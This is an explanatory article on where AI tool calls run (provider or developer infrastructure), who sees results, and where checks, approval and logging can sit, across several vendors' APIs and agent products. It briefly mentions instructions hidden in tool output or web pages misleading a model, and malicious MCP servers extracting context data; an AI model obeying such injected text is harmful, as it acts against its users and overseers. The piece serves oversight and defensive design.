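# Server-side and client-side tool execution in AI model APIs: who runs the call, who sees the result, and where oversight can sit

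## What happens when a model calls a tool, and who runs it?

Tool calling, or function calling, is a feature of the application programming interfaces (APIs) through which companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to AI language models. A language model by itself only produces output for someone to read. Tool calling lets it also produce a structured request for an operation, such as a web search, a database query or a shell command. Other software carries out the operation and returns the result to the model, which reads it before continuing. Developers use tool calling to build assistants that can look things up and act on outside systems, and most of what the industry calls "agents" is a model repeating this cycle many times.

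The software that carries out a tool call can run in either of two places. A client-side tool runs in the application of the developer, the person or organisation whose program calls the API. A server-side tool runs on, or is invoked from, the infrastructure of the provider, the company that runs the model. The model's output looks much the same in both cases, but whoever controls the machine that runs a call has the best chance to inspect, refuse or log it.

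### The request and the parties to it

"The model never runs anything on its own," according to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models. The model outputs a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and arguments in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. If the call is to delete a file, the file remains until a program reads the call and acts on it.

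Besides the provider and the developer, two more parties have a stake in what happens next. The end user is the person who types a question into the developer's application: a customer, an employee, sometimes the developer. The outside service is whatever system receives the call in the end, such as a search engine, a file host or a payment system. It takes no part in the exchange between application and model, so it is easy to forget, but it gets a real network request. That request comes from the developer's machine if the tool is client-side and from the provider's if it is server-side. (Some tools, such as a calculator, have no outside service at all.)

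In an invented example, a planning document on a firm's shared drive gives the 2025 revenue of a supplier, Norvale, as 412 million euros. An end user asks the firm's assistant to find that figure and check it against the web. The assistant needs two tools, one to read the drive and one to search the web.

### The client-side loop

In the client-side form the developer writes both tools. The application's first request to the API holds the end user's question and a definition of each tool. In Anthropic's format, the definition of the drive reader could look like this:

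```json
{
  "name": "read_drive_file",
  "description": "Return the text of one document on the shared drive.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "path": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["path"]
  }
}
```

The model receives no other information about the tool. The developer keeps the tool's code, including the drive's password and the list of folders the tool may open.

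The model's response contains a `tool_use` block and a stop reason, a field that gives the reason why the model stopped generating:

```json
{
  "stop_reason": "tool_use",
  "content": [
    {
      "type": "tool_use",
      "id": "toolu_01",
      "name": "read_drive_file",
      "input": { "path": "planning/suppliers.docx" }
    }
  ]
}
```

Nothing more happens until the application acts. It opens the file with its own credentials and wraps the text in a `tool_result` block, which carries the identifier of the call it answers:

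```json
{
  "type": "tool_result",
  "tool_use_id": "toolu_01",
  "content": "Norvale: revenue 2025, EUR 412m"
}
```

The application then sends a second request with the original question, the model's response and this block. The figure is now in the model's context, which is the text and other data it can read when it produces its next output. The model emits another `tool_use` block, this time for the search tool. The application runs the search through the developer's chosen search service and sends a third request. The model writes its answer, and the stop reason changes to `end_turn`. The task has taken three requests and two tool runs, and both tools ran on the developer's side.

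Programmers would write this as a loop that continues while the stop reason is `tool_use`. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists other ways the loop can end besides the model finishing its response: the response reaches a length limit (`max_tokens`), fills the model's context (`model_context_window_exceeded`) or reaches a string the developer chose as a stopping point (`stop_sequence`), or the model declines to respond (`refusal`).

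Other providers use different names for the same exchange. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes five steps, in which the API sends the application a `function_call` item and the application returns a `function_call_output` item with the same `call_id`. xAI's *Function Calling*, for the Grok models, uses the same names. Both companies also let the application send only the new results and the previous response's identifier. The provider then supplies the earlier conversation from its own storage.

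The model cannot check what the application did between two requests. In the sample code in Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, the application receives a weather tool call for San Francisco and returns the fixed placeholder text "15 degrees Celsius, partly cloudy" without looking anything up. The model then reports this as the current weather. A developer can also use the interval between requests to strip personal data from a document before the model reads it, or to return a refusal instead of the document.

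### The server-side loop

In the server-side form the application sends one request. It holds the end user's question, an entry that switches on the provider's web search tool, and the address of a remote MCP server for the drive. (An MCP server is a program that offers tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard. Someone other than the provider usually runs it, so the drive half of the task is really an in-between arrangement, though the application takes as little part in it as in the search.)

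The loop now turns inside the provider's infrastructure. Anthropic's *Web search tool* describes its course for a search: the model decides when to search, the API executes the search and gives the model the results, this may repeat several times within a single request, and the model ends with an answer that cites its sources. The application's code does nothing in the meantime. When the response arrives, it contains the drive call and its result, and then the search call and its result:

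```json
[
  {
    "type": "server_tool_use",
    "id": "srvtoolu_02",
    "name": "web_search",
    "input": { "query": "Norvale annual revenue 2025" }
  },
  {
    "type": "web_search_tool_result",
    "tool_use_id": "srvtoolu_02",
    "content": ["(search results)"]
  }
]
```

The final answer follows in the same response, with the stop reason `end_turn`. The prefix `srvtoolu_` distinguishes server-side calls from the ones that the application has to run, and the application never builds a `tool_result` for them. The developer may not be able to read the full result, because providers encrypt or omit some of it. An application can also stream the response, receiving it piece by piece as the model produces it. According to Anthropic's *Server tools*, the call then arrives as the model writes it and the result block arrives whole, so a developer can follow a search as it happens, but doing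 so does not delay the search.

OpenAI describes the same kind of loop for shell commands in an engineering post on its Responses API, the company's main interface for agents. The model proposes a command, the API service forwards it to a container (an isolated computing environment), and the output returns to the model's context for the next step. When the tool is the developer's own, the API "yields control back to the client", so the client drives the loop instead.

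Server-side execution appeals to developers partly because one request replaces three. When Anthropic announced its search tool, it also pointed out that developers no longer need to manage their own search infrastructure. It charged $10 per 1,000 searches, plus the usual cost of the text.

### Why "built-in" does not mean server-side

Many of the tools that a provider supplies run in the developer's application rather than on the provider's machines. For example, Anthropic publishes the schemas, meaning the names and argument formats, of tools for running shell commands (`bash`), editing text files, keeping notes in a memory directory, and controlling a desktop or a browser. The developer's application receives calls to these tools as ordinary `tool_use` blocks, runs them, and sends back ordinary results. Anthropic has trained the model on these exact schemas, so the model calls these tools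 more reliably and recovers from errors better than it would with home-made equivalents.

Anthropic also offers a code execution tool that runs Python and shell commands in a container on Anthropic's servers. The same command from the same model can therefore run on the server side or the client side, depending on which tool the developer listed. OpenAI offers a single shell tool that runs either in a container the company manages or in an environment the developer hosts, so the tool's name alone does not determine where a command runs. Microsoft's *Use the shell tool with the Azure OpenAI Responses API* describes the same two modes on Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI's older tool, which its *Local shell* now marks as outdated, ran only on the developer's or user's machine.

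Message formats are a better guide to who runs a tool than the providers' own descriptions, which have added to the confusion. OpenAI's *New tools for building agents*, a forum post at the launch of the Responses API, described built-in tools as ones that "execute tool calls and add results automatically to the conversation context". That is true of web search but not of computer use, which OpenAI released the same day as a built-in tool and which leaves the developer to turn the model's clicks and keystrokes into commands. In OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the technical reference for the API, a `computer_call` item carries an identifier for the application's reply, which is a screenshot. A `file_search_call` item has no such field because OpenAI has run the search.

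Google's *Combine built-in tools and function calling* explains this most clearly, with a table that lists the "execution side" of every tool. The three providers compare as follows.

| Operation | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Provider runs it | Provider runs it | Provider runs it |
| Code and shell commands | Provider runs the code execution tool; developer runs `bash` | Either runs the shell tool, by the developer's setting | Provider runs the code execution tool |
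| Control of a desktop or browser | Developer runs it | Developer runs it | Developer runs it |
| The developer's own functions | Developer runs them | Developer runs them | Developer runs them |

### Pauses and mixed turns

Applications often combine server-side and client-side tools, and a server-side loop sometimes stops before it has finished. Anthropic has documented the resulting complications in some detail.

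The first concerns the length of a server-side loop, which is capped by default at ten iterations per request. If the model is still working when it reaches the cap, the API returns a response with the stop reason `pause_turn`. To continue, the application sends the conversation again with the paused response unchanged and the same tools defined. It must also return the identifier of any container in use, or the files from earlier in the turn are lost. The continued turn may pause again. The sample code in *Stop reasons and fallback* resends automatically up to a limit of five requests, which allows about fifty iterations before the developer's program does anything except continue the turn. A paused response can even end with a call that has not run yet. A developer could inspect the call then, but `pause_turn` is a limit on running time and occurs wherever the iteration count runs out.

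A model can call client-side and server-side tools in the same turn. Suppose the firm keeps the drive reader in its own application, because the documents are confidential, and uses Anthropic's web search. The end user's question already names Norvale, so the model may well emit both calls at once. The API then runs neither call and immediately returns both blocks with the stop reason `tool_use`. According to Anthropic, the application can recognize this state only by looking for a server-side call whose identifier has no matching result block. The application reads the document and sends back only the `tool_result`. The API then runs the search and the model continues, with the search results at the start of the next response.

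The call and its result therefore appear in two separate responses. The second response does not repeat the call, so anyone reconstructing what the assistant did has to match the two by identifier.

The follow-up request fails if the developer adds text after the tool results, because the text would end the model's turn while the search was still pending. It also fails if the developer removes the search tool. So a developer who sees a worrying query in the pending call cannot delete it and continue with the rest; the simple remedy is to abandon the turn. The chance to inspect the query is also a weak safeguard, because it depends on how the model groups its calls. If the model had read the document first and searched afterwards, the search would have run inside the second request, and the developer would have learned of it only once it was under way or finished.

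A program or an auditor can also mistake a finished tool call for a pending request. This is easy to do with xAI's software library, where the list of tool calls in a response mixes those that xAI's servers have already executed with those the client still has to run. xAI tells developers to check the type of each call and execute only the client-side ones.

### From function calling to built-in tools

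Client-side calling came first. On 13 June 2023, OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) introduced versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuned to detect when a function was needed and to output JSON arguments for it. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) explained the same day that the model returns a description of the function to call, and "your code executes the function". OpenAI warned in the announcement that instructions in untrusted tool output could lead the model to take unintended actions. It advised developers to use only trusted tools and to ask the user for confirmation before steps such as sending an email or making a purchase. Developers could easily follow this advice because their own code ran every call.

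Provider-run tools reached OpenAI's API five months later. OpenAI's *New models and developer products announced at DevDay* (2023), published on 6 November, introduced the Assistants API, a separate interface for building assistants. It came with Code Interpreter, which runs code, and Retrieval, which searches documents, alongside function calling (InfoQ, 2023). The Assistants API remained in beta, and most developers stayed with the older interface.

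Anthropic did the same a little later. According to its *Claude Platform release notes*, client-side tool use left beta on 30 May 2024, and the first computer use tools, also client-side, were released on 22 October. Google had built-in search and code execution in the experimental release of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 11 December 2024, according to the copy of its changelog in Apidog's *Google Gemini API*.

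In 2025, server-side tools moved into the main interfaces. OpenAI launched the Responses API on 11 March with web search, file search and computer use, and announced a plan to retire the Assistants API by mid-2026 (*New tools for building agents*, 2025). Anthropic added web search on 7 May, code execution and connections to remote MCP servers on 22 May, and a tool that fetches whole web pages on 10 September. Google took longer to combine server-side and client-side tools. In March 2026, Cocirio and Schmid (2026) announced in *Gemini API tooling updates* that developers could pass built-in tools and their own functions in the same request.

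Client-side execution is the older form and, at least at Anthropic, still the more common one. The company says that tools developers define and run themselves account for "the vast majority" of tool-use traffic.

### What the place of execution can change

Where a tool call runs affects who can see it. A client-side call runs only if it passes through the developer's application, so the developer can see its name and arguments. The provider can see them too, along with whatever result the application returns, because both travel through the API. The provider does not see how the application produces that result, as the weather example shows. With a server-side call, the provider's systems handle everything, and the developer sees only what the provider chooses to put in the response.

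Where a tool runs also affects who can stop a call. In the client-side loop, the developer controls what happens between the model's request and its execution, and can add any check there, including human approval. If the application does nothing, the call doesn't run. In the server-side loop, this step happens inside the provider's infrastructure. A developer can set limits in advance, for instance by leaving a tool out of the API request, capping the number of searches or listing the web domains the model may reach, but can stop a particular call only if the provider has built a way to do so.

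A developer who runs the tool can log the raw output, errors and time of each run on machines they control. When the provider runs the tool, the provider has the fullest record, and the developer has a copy of what the provider returned, if the application saved it.

A developer can fail to use these opportunities. If an application executes every `tool_use` block without inspecting it, the developer sees no more in practice than if the provider had executed the tools. Software libraries make this easy to do. Anthropic's Tool Runner, for example, executes the developer's tools and sends the results back automatically, so the developer has to put any checks or logging in the tool's own code or in the loop around it.

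## What arrangements lie between the two?

The drive lookup in the Norvale example fits neither form well, because the labels "server-side" and "client-side" combine three separate questions: who runs the agent loop (the repeated cycle of call, execution and result), who runs the tool's code, and whose network sends the requests to other machines. The answer to all three is the developer for an ordinary client-side tool and the provider for the provider's own web search.

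During 2026 Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic released products that split the work between provider and customer. In most of them, the provider runs the loop and the tool's code runs on the customer's side, often in a sandbox (a container or similar isolated environment).

| Arrangement | Who runs the agent loop | Who runs the tool's code | Whose network the outbound request leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
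| Client-side tool | Developer | Developer | Developer's |
| Provider's own web search | Provider | Provider | Provider's |
| Remote MCP server | Provider | The server's operator | Provider's as far as the server, the operator's beyond it |
| Amazon Bedrock with a Lambda function | Amazon | Customer's function, on Amazon's machines | The function's, in the customer's Amazon account |
| Amazon Bedrock with AgentCore Gateway | Amazon | Whoever runs the tool behind the gateway | Amazon's as far as the tool, the tool operator's beyond it |
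| OpenAI Agents API with a self-hosted sandbox | OpenAI | Customer | Customer's |
| Agents API, MCP connection from "service" | OpenAI | The server's operator | OpenAI's as far as the server, the operator's beyond it |
| Agents API, MCP connection from "environment" | OpenAI | The server's operator | The sandbox's as far as the server, the operator's beyond it |
| Claude Managed Agents with a self-hosted sandbox | Anthropic | Customer, or a hosting company it picks | The same party's |
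| Private MCP server behind a tunnel | Provider | Customer | Provider's, through the tunnel, as far as the server; the customer's beyond it |
| Claude Managed Agents, wholly self-hosted | Customer | Customer | Customer's |

Some rows name two networks because a call to an MCP server can involve two requests. The first goes to the server, which may then send a second to the file store or database behind it. The model runs on a provider's machines in every row.

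### A remote MCP server that the provider calls

OpenAI documents this exchange in detail for its Responses API. The developer adds an entry to the request's list of tools, which for the Norvale drive could look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "mcp",
  "server_label": "company_drive",
  "server_url": "https://mcp.example.com/drive",
  "allowed_tools": ["read_drive_file"]
}
```

OpenAI's API first fetches the list of tools from the server. The list goes into the model's context and also appears in the response as an `mcp_list_tools` item. Unlike in the client-side loop, the tool definitions come from whoever operates the server, and the developer may never have read them. The developer can use the `allowed_tools` field to import only certain tools. OpenAI does not fetch the list again while the `mcp_list_tools` item remains in the context. If the developer drops the item, the API fetches the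 list again, and the definitions may have changed.

When the model calls one of the tools, OpenAI's API sends the call to the server and adds the server's output to the context. The response records the call and its output in a single `mcp_call` item, with an error field for failed calls. By default, OpenAI asks for the developer's approval before it shares data with the server, but the developer can turn this off. The server receives the arguments, which the model writes from what is in its context, and OpenAI warns that a malicious server can extract sensitive data from anything in that context.

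Anthropic's equivalent takes the server's address in an `mcp_servers` list, and requests that use it still carry a beta header.

OpenAI also built connectors, ready-made links to services such as Gmail, Google Drive, Dropbox and SharePoint. The developer passes a `connector_id` in place of the server's address, and the calls look the same as any other MCP call. OpenAI has deprecated `connector_id` for models released after 1 September 2026, though it still works with older models. With a newer model, a developer who wants to read Gmail has to find or run an MCP server for it. That adds an operator to the arrangement, and OpenAI cautions that it has not verified remote servers.

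### Amazon Bedrock and the customer's own function

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers models from several companies through a service called Amazon Bedrock, so AWS is the provider here. Bedrock's server-side mode can call a Lambda function, which is customer code that AWS runs on demand without the customer maintaining a server.

According to AWS's *Server-side tool use*, the function must handle two kinds of MCP message. It answers `tools/list` with the names, descriptions and argument formats of its tools, and it answers `tools/call` by running the requested tool and returning the output. The function is in effect a small MCP server that Bedrock invokes without using a web address. The developer deploys the function and puts its Amazon identifier in the request. Bedrock fetches the tool list, shows it to the model, invokes the function whenever the model calls a tool, and feeds the output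 back, while the application waits for one response. The function fails unless it has the same permissions as the application that called the model.

The identifier goes in the `connector_id` field. Bedrock adopted the format of OpenAI's Responses API, and AWS's guide still specifies this field, although OpenAI has deprecated it for newer models on its own service. This difference could easily cause problems for a developer who moves code between the two platforms.

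AWS describes the mode as running tools in "a trusted, backend environment, not on the client". This is accurate from the application's side, since it takes no part in the calls. But the customer wrote the function and can put a check or a log entry in it, just as with a client-side tool. The customer therefore has more control in this mode than it has over a provider's web search.

The other mode replaces the single function with AgentCore Gateway, AWS's managed entry point to a collection of tools. The gateway can route a call to a Lambda function, a web API or another MCP server, so the request alone does not show who runs the code. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports server-side tool execution with AgentCore Gateway* (2026) announced on 24 February 2026 that this mode was generally available for every model accessible through Bedrock's Responses API. This mode has no approval step.

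AWS introduced server-side tools with gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open-weight models from OpenAI. On Bedrock, these models also come with a note-keeping tool and a task-tracking tool, which AWS makes available even when the request doesn't list them. Developers therefore can't block these two tools by leaving them out of the request, which is one of the simplest limits they can set on other tools.

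### OpenAI's Agents API

OpenAI's Agents API has been in public beta since 10 September 2026 (*Introducing the Agents API*, 2026). OpenAI runs the harness, the software that drives the agent loop. The harness sends the context to the model, passes on the tool calls, condenses old material when the context fills up, and coordinates any helper agents. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, uses the same harness. The customer chooses whether the agent's commands run in a sandbox at OpenAI, in a sandbox at a partner company, or on the customer's own machine.

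OpenAI's *Self-hosted sandboxes* sets out the last of these. The steps are as follows.

1. The application creates a session and sets its environment type to `self_hosted`. The API returns an environment ID and a URL.
2. The customer starts a program called `codex exec-server`, the executor, inside the sandbox and gives it both values.
3. The executor registers with OpenAI and opens a WebSocket, a lasting connection that carries messages in both directions.
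4. The application sends a task. Work starts once the session has both a task and a connected environment.
5. OpenAI's harness sends commands over the WebSocket. The executor runs them, or reads and writes the files, and returns the results.

OpenAI notes that "all connections are outbound," meaning that the customer's side opens them. The customer's firewall has to allow traffic to two OpenAI addresses but doesn't have to accept connections from outside, which keeps strangers out. Once the WebSocket is open, however, OpenAI's harness can have the executor run shell commands inside the customer's network, even though the connection is outbound.

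The application also does less than in the client-side loop. It can follow a stream of events about the session, but OpenAI's harness sends commands directly to the executor. The customer owns the machine and runs a program written by OpenAI on it. OpenAI publishes the harness's source code, so customers can study how the loop works, but OpenAI operates the copy that runs the loop.

In this API, a separate setting, `connection_origin`, determines where the connection to an MCP server starts. Suppose the Norvale firm's drive server has an address that works only inside the office network. Under the default value, `service`, OpenAI connects from its own machines, so the connection fails. If the developer sets `environment`, the connection starts from the session's sandbox, and a self-hosted sandbox on the office network can reach the drive server. With a third method, stdio, the executor starts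 the MCP server as a process in the sandbox and exchanges messages with it directly.

According to OpenAI's *MCP connections*, OpenAI makes the connection whenever the developer omits the setting, even if the session has a self-hosted sandbox. `environment` refers to the session's environment, which may be a sandbox that OpenAI hosts. A reviewer therefore has to check both `connection_origin` and the environment type to find out whose network a request leaves. Under any of these settings, the result goes back to the agent at OpenAI, and the application does not handle the individual calls.

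### Claude Managed Agents

Anthropic had launched a similar product five months earlier. *Agenti Claude gestiti* (2026), the Italian edition of the launch announcement, dates the public beta to 8 April 2026. According to the *Claude Managed Agents overview*, a developer defines an agent (a model with its instructions and tools) and an environment, then starts a session that runs the agent in that environment. The application and the agent exchange messages called events, and Anthropic's service keeps the full event history. The product is still in beta.

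Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026), an engineering post from the day of the launch, describes the design as "decoupling the brain from the hands". The brain is the harness, which calls the model, and the hands are the sandbox, where the agent's code runs. Anthropic first hosted both, then let customers supply their own sandbox, a change that Noqta's *Anthropic Adds Self-Hosted Sandboxes and MCP Tunnels to Claude Managed Agents* (2026) dates to 19 May 2026.

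Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* explains that each self-hosted environment has a queue at Anthropic, which the customer polls with a program called a worker. When the application starts a session, Anthropic places it on the queue. The worker claims the session and downloads the agent's skills (packaged instructions) and memory. The model, which runs at Anthropic, requests tool calls, and the worker runs each one on the customer's machine and posts the result back. The worker needs only outbound HTTPS, the encrypted web protocol. If no worker is connected, the session waits in the queue.

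Anthropic's guide includes a test of who runs the tool's code. The developer asks the agent to run `uname -a`, which describes the operating system, and save the output to a file. The developer then opens the file on the worker's machine and finds that it describes that machine.

A "self-hosted" sandbox can run with a third-party hosting company instead of on the customer's own hardware. Anthropic supports several such companies, including Cloudflare, Daytona, Modal and Vercel. In Cloudflare's version, Anthropic runs the loop, Cloudflare's machines run the tool's code, and a control program in the customer's Cloudflare account applies rules to each session's outbound traffic.

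A self-hosted sandbox does not move the agent's MCP connections either. Anthropic still contacts the MCP servers from its own infrastructure unless the developer wraps them as custom tools for the worker to run. OpenAI's customers can move these connections by changing `connection_origin`.

Self-hosted sandboxes are in beta on Anthropic's own API and on its services sold through AWS and Google Cloud. Shortly after the launch, the consultancy Digital Applied (2026) noted that the feature lacked AWS support and agent memory. Anthropic has since added both. Anthropic uses the same pattern for its coding agent, Claude Code. It says that a "runner" on the customer's host claims queued sessions, and that Anthropic never connects into the customer's network. This version is in public beta for Team and Enterprise plans, according to *Run Claude Code sessions on your own compute*.

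On 12 November 2026 Anthropic let customers run the loop as well. Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026) introduced a private beta in which the customer operates the Managed Agents server, its database and the workers. Model requests go to Anthropic, to a cloud company that offers Claude, or through the customer's own gateway. This arrangement is client-side on all three questions, except that Anthropic wrote the software that runs the loop. KIberblick's *Claude Managed Agents jetzt im eigenen Netz* (2026) notes that customers can get access only through their Anthropic account team.

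### Tunnels to private servers

A provider must be able to reach a remote MCP server to call it, but many companies do not want their internal servers on the public internet. A tunnel solves this by having the customer's side open a connection, which the provider then uses to send its MCP requests.

In Anthropic's version, the customer runs two programs. One is `cloudflared`, a connector made by the network company Cloudflare, which opens an outbound connection to Cloudflare's network. The other is a proxy from Anthropic, which passes each request to the right MCP server. Each server gets a hostname under the customer's tunnel domain, and the developer enters that address in the API request like any other MCP address. According to Anthropic's *MCP tunnels*, the request goes from Anthropic to Cloudflare, through the open connection to the proxy, and on to the server. The response returns by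 the same route.

Encryption between Anthropic and the proxy prevents Cloudflare from reading the requests and answers. Cloudflare still learns the network address and a fingerprint of the host running the connector, the tunnel's subdomain, and the timing and volume of the traffic. When Anthropic announced tunnels, it described the traffic as "encrypted end to end", which is accurate, but Anthropic is one of the ends and can therefore read the requests and answers.

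Anthropic's tunnels launched on the same day as its self-hosted sandboxes, but they are still a research preview that customers must request access to. Anthropic makes no promise about uptime and may withdraw them at any time. They work with Managed Agents, the Messages API and the Claude app, where a customer's employees use the tunnelled servers as custom connectors.

OpenAI's counterpart is Secure MCP Tunnel. The customer downloads a tunnel client, and the developer puts a `tunnel_id` in the request in place of `server_url`. It existed by 30 May 2026, when Inerciatech's *MCP Tunnels* (2026) described it alongside Anthropic's. The tunnel does much the same as setting `connection_origin` to `environment`, but it also works in the Responses API, where the developer has no agent sandbox from which to start the connection.

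### What still reaches the provider

A tool's result has to enter the model's context, so a provider that runs the loop receives the result wherever the tool ran.

Suppose the Norvale firm gives a Claude agent a self-hosted sandbox with access to the shared drive, and the model calls a tool to read `planning/suppliers.docx`. The worker opens the file on the firm's machine and sends the text to Anthropic, including the figure of 412 million euros. Anthropic does not receive documents the agent leaves unopened, temporary files, or traffic between the sandbox and internal systems, except for anything that appears in a tool's output. It does receive the user's question, the agent's instructions and the arguments of every call. It also stores the agent's skills and memory, and the sandbox holds a copy of them.

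Anthropic's documentation says that "Tool inputs and outputs still flow to Managed Agents on Anthropic's side." But *New in Claude Managed Agents*, Anthropic's launch post for self-hosted sandboxes, says that "sensitive files, packages, services, and data stay within your enterprise perimeter" and that "files and repositories don't leave". The post also mentions that the loop stays at Anthropic, from which an attentive reader could infer that the contents of files the agent reads are sent there. The claim that files don't leave holds for files the agent never reads, but it is misleading for a coding agent, which spends much of its time reading a repository.

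Anthropic's claim about network traffic is more accurate. Digital Applied quotes launch documentation in which the agent's code, filesystem and "network egress" (its outbound traffic) "never leave your environment". If a command in the sandbox downloads a package, the request goes out from the customer's network, where the customer's firewall can block it. Anthropic's calls to MCP servers are an exception.

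Sandbox vendors have repeated the broader claim. Sprites' *Claude Managed Agents* says that the agent's code, filesystem and network egress "never leave your infrastructure". It then says that tool inputs and outputs flow back to Anthropic but "everything the tools touch stays in the Sprite", the vendor's name for its sandbox. Those two statements conflict when a tool returns a file's contents, because the contents then go to Anthropic. OpenAI's guide makes a narrower claim, offering "more control over the agent's environment". OpenAI also warns that a self-hosted sandbox does not make the Agents API eligible for zero data retention, the setting under which a provider keeps no inputs or outputs.

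Running all of Managed Agents in-house changes more, because the session history moves to the customer's database. In *Self-hosted Managed Agents*, Jeroen Vonk (2026) compares Anthropic's announcement with its documentation. The headline places the agents "inside your security perimeter", but Vonk points out that every model call leaves that perimeter carrying the contents of the files the agent has read, the output of its commands and the pages it has fetched. If the calls go to Anthropic's API, each one also carries identifiers for the session, the agent and the environment, which the customer cannot turn off. A customer who sends the calls to Amazon, Google or Microsoft instead can keep Anthropic entirely out of the exchange, but the chosen provider then receives the same content.

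Cloud services with similar names can differ in who operates them and who processes the data. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic itself operates Claude Platform on AWS and processes the data outside AWS's infrastructure boundary, whereas AWS is the data processor for Claude on Bedrock. Claude Platform on AWS would therefore not suit a firm that wants to keep its data within AWS.

How much data reaches the provider depends on what the tools return. A command that counts the rows of a customer table sends the provider one number, while a command that prints the table sends every row. With a general shell tool, the model chooses which command to run. A customer who wants a firmer limit can keep the table out of the sandbox and provide a narrower tool that returns only the count.

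## How much of a server-side call does the developer see?

Most server-side tools return the call and its arguments to the developer. Some return the result as readable text, some encrypt it, some return it only if the developer asks for it, and a few don't return it at all.

To find the cause of a wrong revenue figure from the Norvale assistant, the firm's developer needs to know what the model searched for, which pages or documents came back, and what they contained. The table shows how much of this each API returns, according to the providers' online documentation in autumn 2026 (xAI last updated its pages on 10 October).

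| Provider and tool | Call and arguments | Result by default | Result on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: web search, called directly | Query | URL, title and age of each page; page text in encrypted form | No further option |
| Anthropic: web fetch, basic version | URL | Full text of the page, or the PDF | Not needed |
| Anthropic: code execution | Code | Printed output, errors, return code | Not needed |
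| OpenAI: web search | Type of action, usually the queries | Citations in the answer | URLs of all sources; image results |
| OpenAI: file search | Queries | Citations in the answer | Retrieved passages, file names, relevance scores |
| OpenAI: code interpreter | Call item, including the container's identifier | Citations of files the code created | Output of the code |
| OpenAI: remote MCP server | Tool name and arguments | The server's output | Not needed |
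| xAI: web search | Function name and arguments | None | Output through xAI's own library; sources through the Responses API |
| xAI: search of posts on X | Function name and arguments | None | Output, through xAI's own library |
| xAI: code execution, document search | Function name and arguments | None | Output |
| xAI: remote MCP server | Tool name and arguments | Output, through the Responses API only | Output, through xAI's own library |
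| Google: Google Search | Queries | Search suggestions | No option listed |
| Google: Google Maps | Queries | Places, and a token for a map widget | No option listed |
| Google: URL context | URLs | Status, and the URLs retrieved | No option listed |
| Google: file search | None | None | No option listed |
| Google: code execution | A `code_execution` step | A `code_execution_result` step | No option listed |

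### Encrypted search results at Anthropic

If the Norvale assistant uses Anthropic's basic web search, each search result looks like this:

```json
{
  "type": "web_search_result",
  "url": "https://example.com/norvale-results",
  "title": "Norvale: results for 2025",
  "page_age": "March 12, 2026",
  "encrypted_content": "(a long string of encrypted text)"
}
```

The developer learns which pages came back but can't read the text the model received, except for the passages quoted in the answer's citations, which Anthropic limits to 150 characters each. That is probably enough to check a revenue figure, but it won't reveal an instruction hidden elsewhere on the page that misled the model, because uncited text remains encrypted. The developer can open the URL, but the page may have changed by then.

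The application keeps the conversation, so Anthropic returns the encrypted text to it, and the application must send that text back with the next request. The API then decrypts the text and restores the search results to the model's context. If the application changes the text or leaves it out, the request fails. The developer therefore stores and sends text that they can't read or edit.

This explains the purpose of the field, but Anthropic gives no reason for encrypting it. Perhaps the company that supplies the search results restricts their republication, but that is a guess. The reason can't be a general policy of keeping web pages from developers, because Anthropic's web fetch tool returns them in plain text.

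Web fetch takes a URL and returns the page's full text, or the PDF file in a standard text encoding, along with the time of retrieval. Anthropic warns that the text may come from a cache, and the tool cuts it off at any length limit the developer has set. This helps in an investigation because the developer has a copy of what the tool returned, even if the page has since changed. A developer who needs to know what the model read on a page can have the model fetch it instead of relying on the search result.

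Failed searches are easy to overlook. Anthropic's API returns HTTP status 200, the code for success, even when a search fails, and puts the error code inside the result block. A search that runs but finds nothing returns an empty list. A monitoring program that checks only the HTTP status would record both cases as normal searches.

### Results on request at OpenAI and xAI

OpenAI's web search adds a `web_search_call` item to the response for each action, which can be a search, the opening of a page, or a search within a page. OpenAI says search actions usually, but not always, include the queries. The answer cites the most relevant pages by URL and title. To get the URL of every page the model consulted, a developer has to request the `sources` field, which often lists more pages than the answer cites. The field also lists live data feeds, under labels such as `oai-finance`.

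OpenAI's documentation is unclear about whether developers can get the text of the search results, so they would have to test it themselves. Its web search guide mentions a field called `web_search_call.results` only as a way to get raw image results. *Class ResponseIncludable*, a reference page for OpenAI's Java library, describes it as the search results of the call, without limiting them to images. OpenAI's main API reference lists the field as an accepted value but doesn't describe it.

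The file search tool searches documents that the developer has uploaded to OpenAI. The response contains the queries, and the answer cites files by name, but OpenAI's *File search* states that the search results are left out unless the developer requests them. When requested, each result includes the file name, a relevance score between 0 and 1, and the retrieved text.

The developer needs the retrieved text to work out why an answer is wrong. Suppose the Norvale firm has uploaded two versions of its supplier document, one with the 2024 revenue and one with the 2025 revenue. If the assistant wrongly gives the 2024 figure, either the search returned only the 2024 version, or it returned both and the model used the wrong one. The developer would fix the first problem by cleaning up the files and the second by changing the instructions or the model. The citation may name the file the figure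 came from, but only the full results show whether the search also returned the right passage.

A developer reported this limit in *Evals API*, a March 2026 post on OpenAI's forum about the company's service for testing models. For every test item, the service returned the label "File search results:" with nothing after it, and the exported data and dashboard showed the same. The developer could still guess which items had retrieved documents by looking at prompt length in tokens, the word fragments in which providers measure text. Prompts for items that cited files had more than 10,000 tokens, compared with about 3,000 for items without documents.

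OpenAI's code interpreter, which runs Python in a container, also omits its output by default. The answer cites any files the code created, and OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* explains how to download them while the container is active. In *BUG*, a thread on the same forum, a developer whose printed outputs had all come back empty solved the problem by requesting `code_interpreter_call.outputs`, and asked OpenAI to document the requirement. The API reference now describes the field.

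A developer who wants all three kinds of detail would add this to the request:

```json
{
  "include": [
    "web_search_call.action.sources",
    "file_search_call.results",
    "code_interpreter_call.outputs"
  ]
}
```

Calls to remote MCP servers need no such request, since the `mcp_call` item always contains both the arguments and the server's output. So by default OpenAI shows developers what a remote server returned but not which passages OpenAI retrieved from their own files. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, but it may follow from the security advice in its MCP guide, where OpenAI urges developers to review the data they share with these servers and check what comes back.

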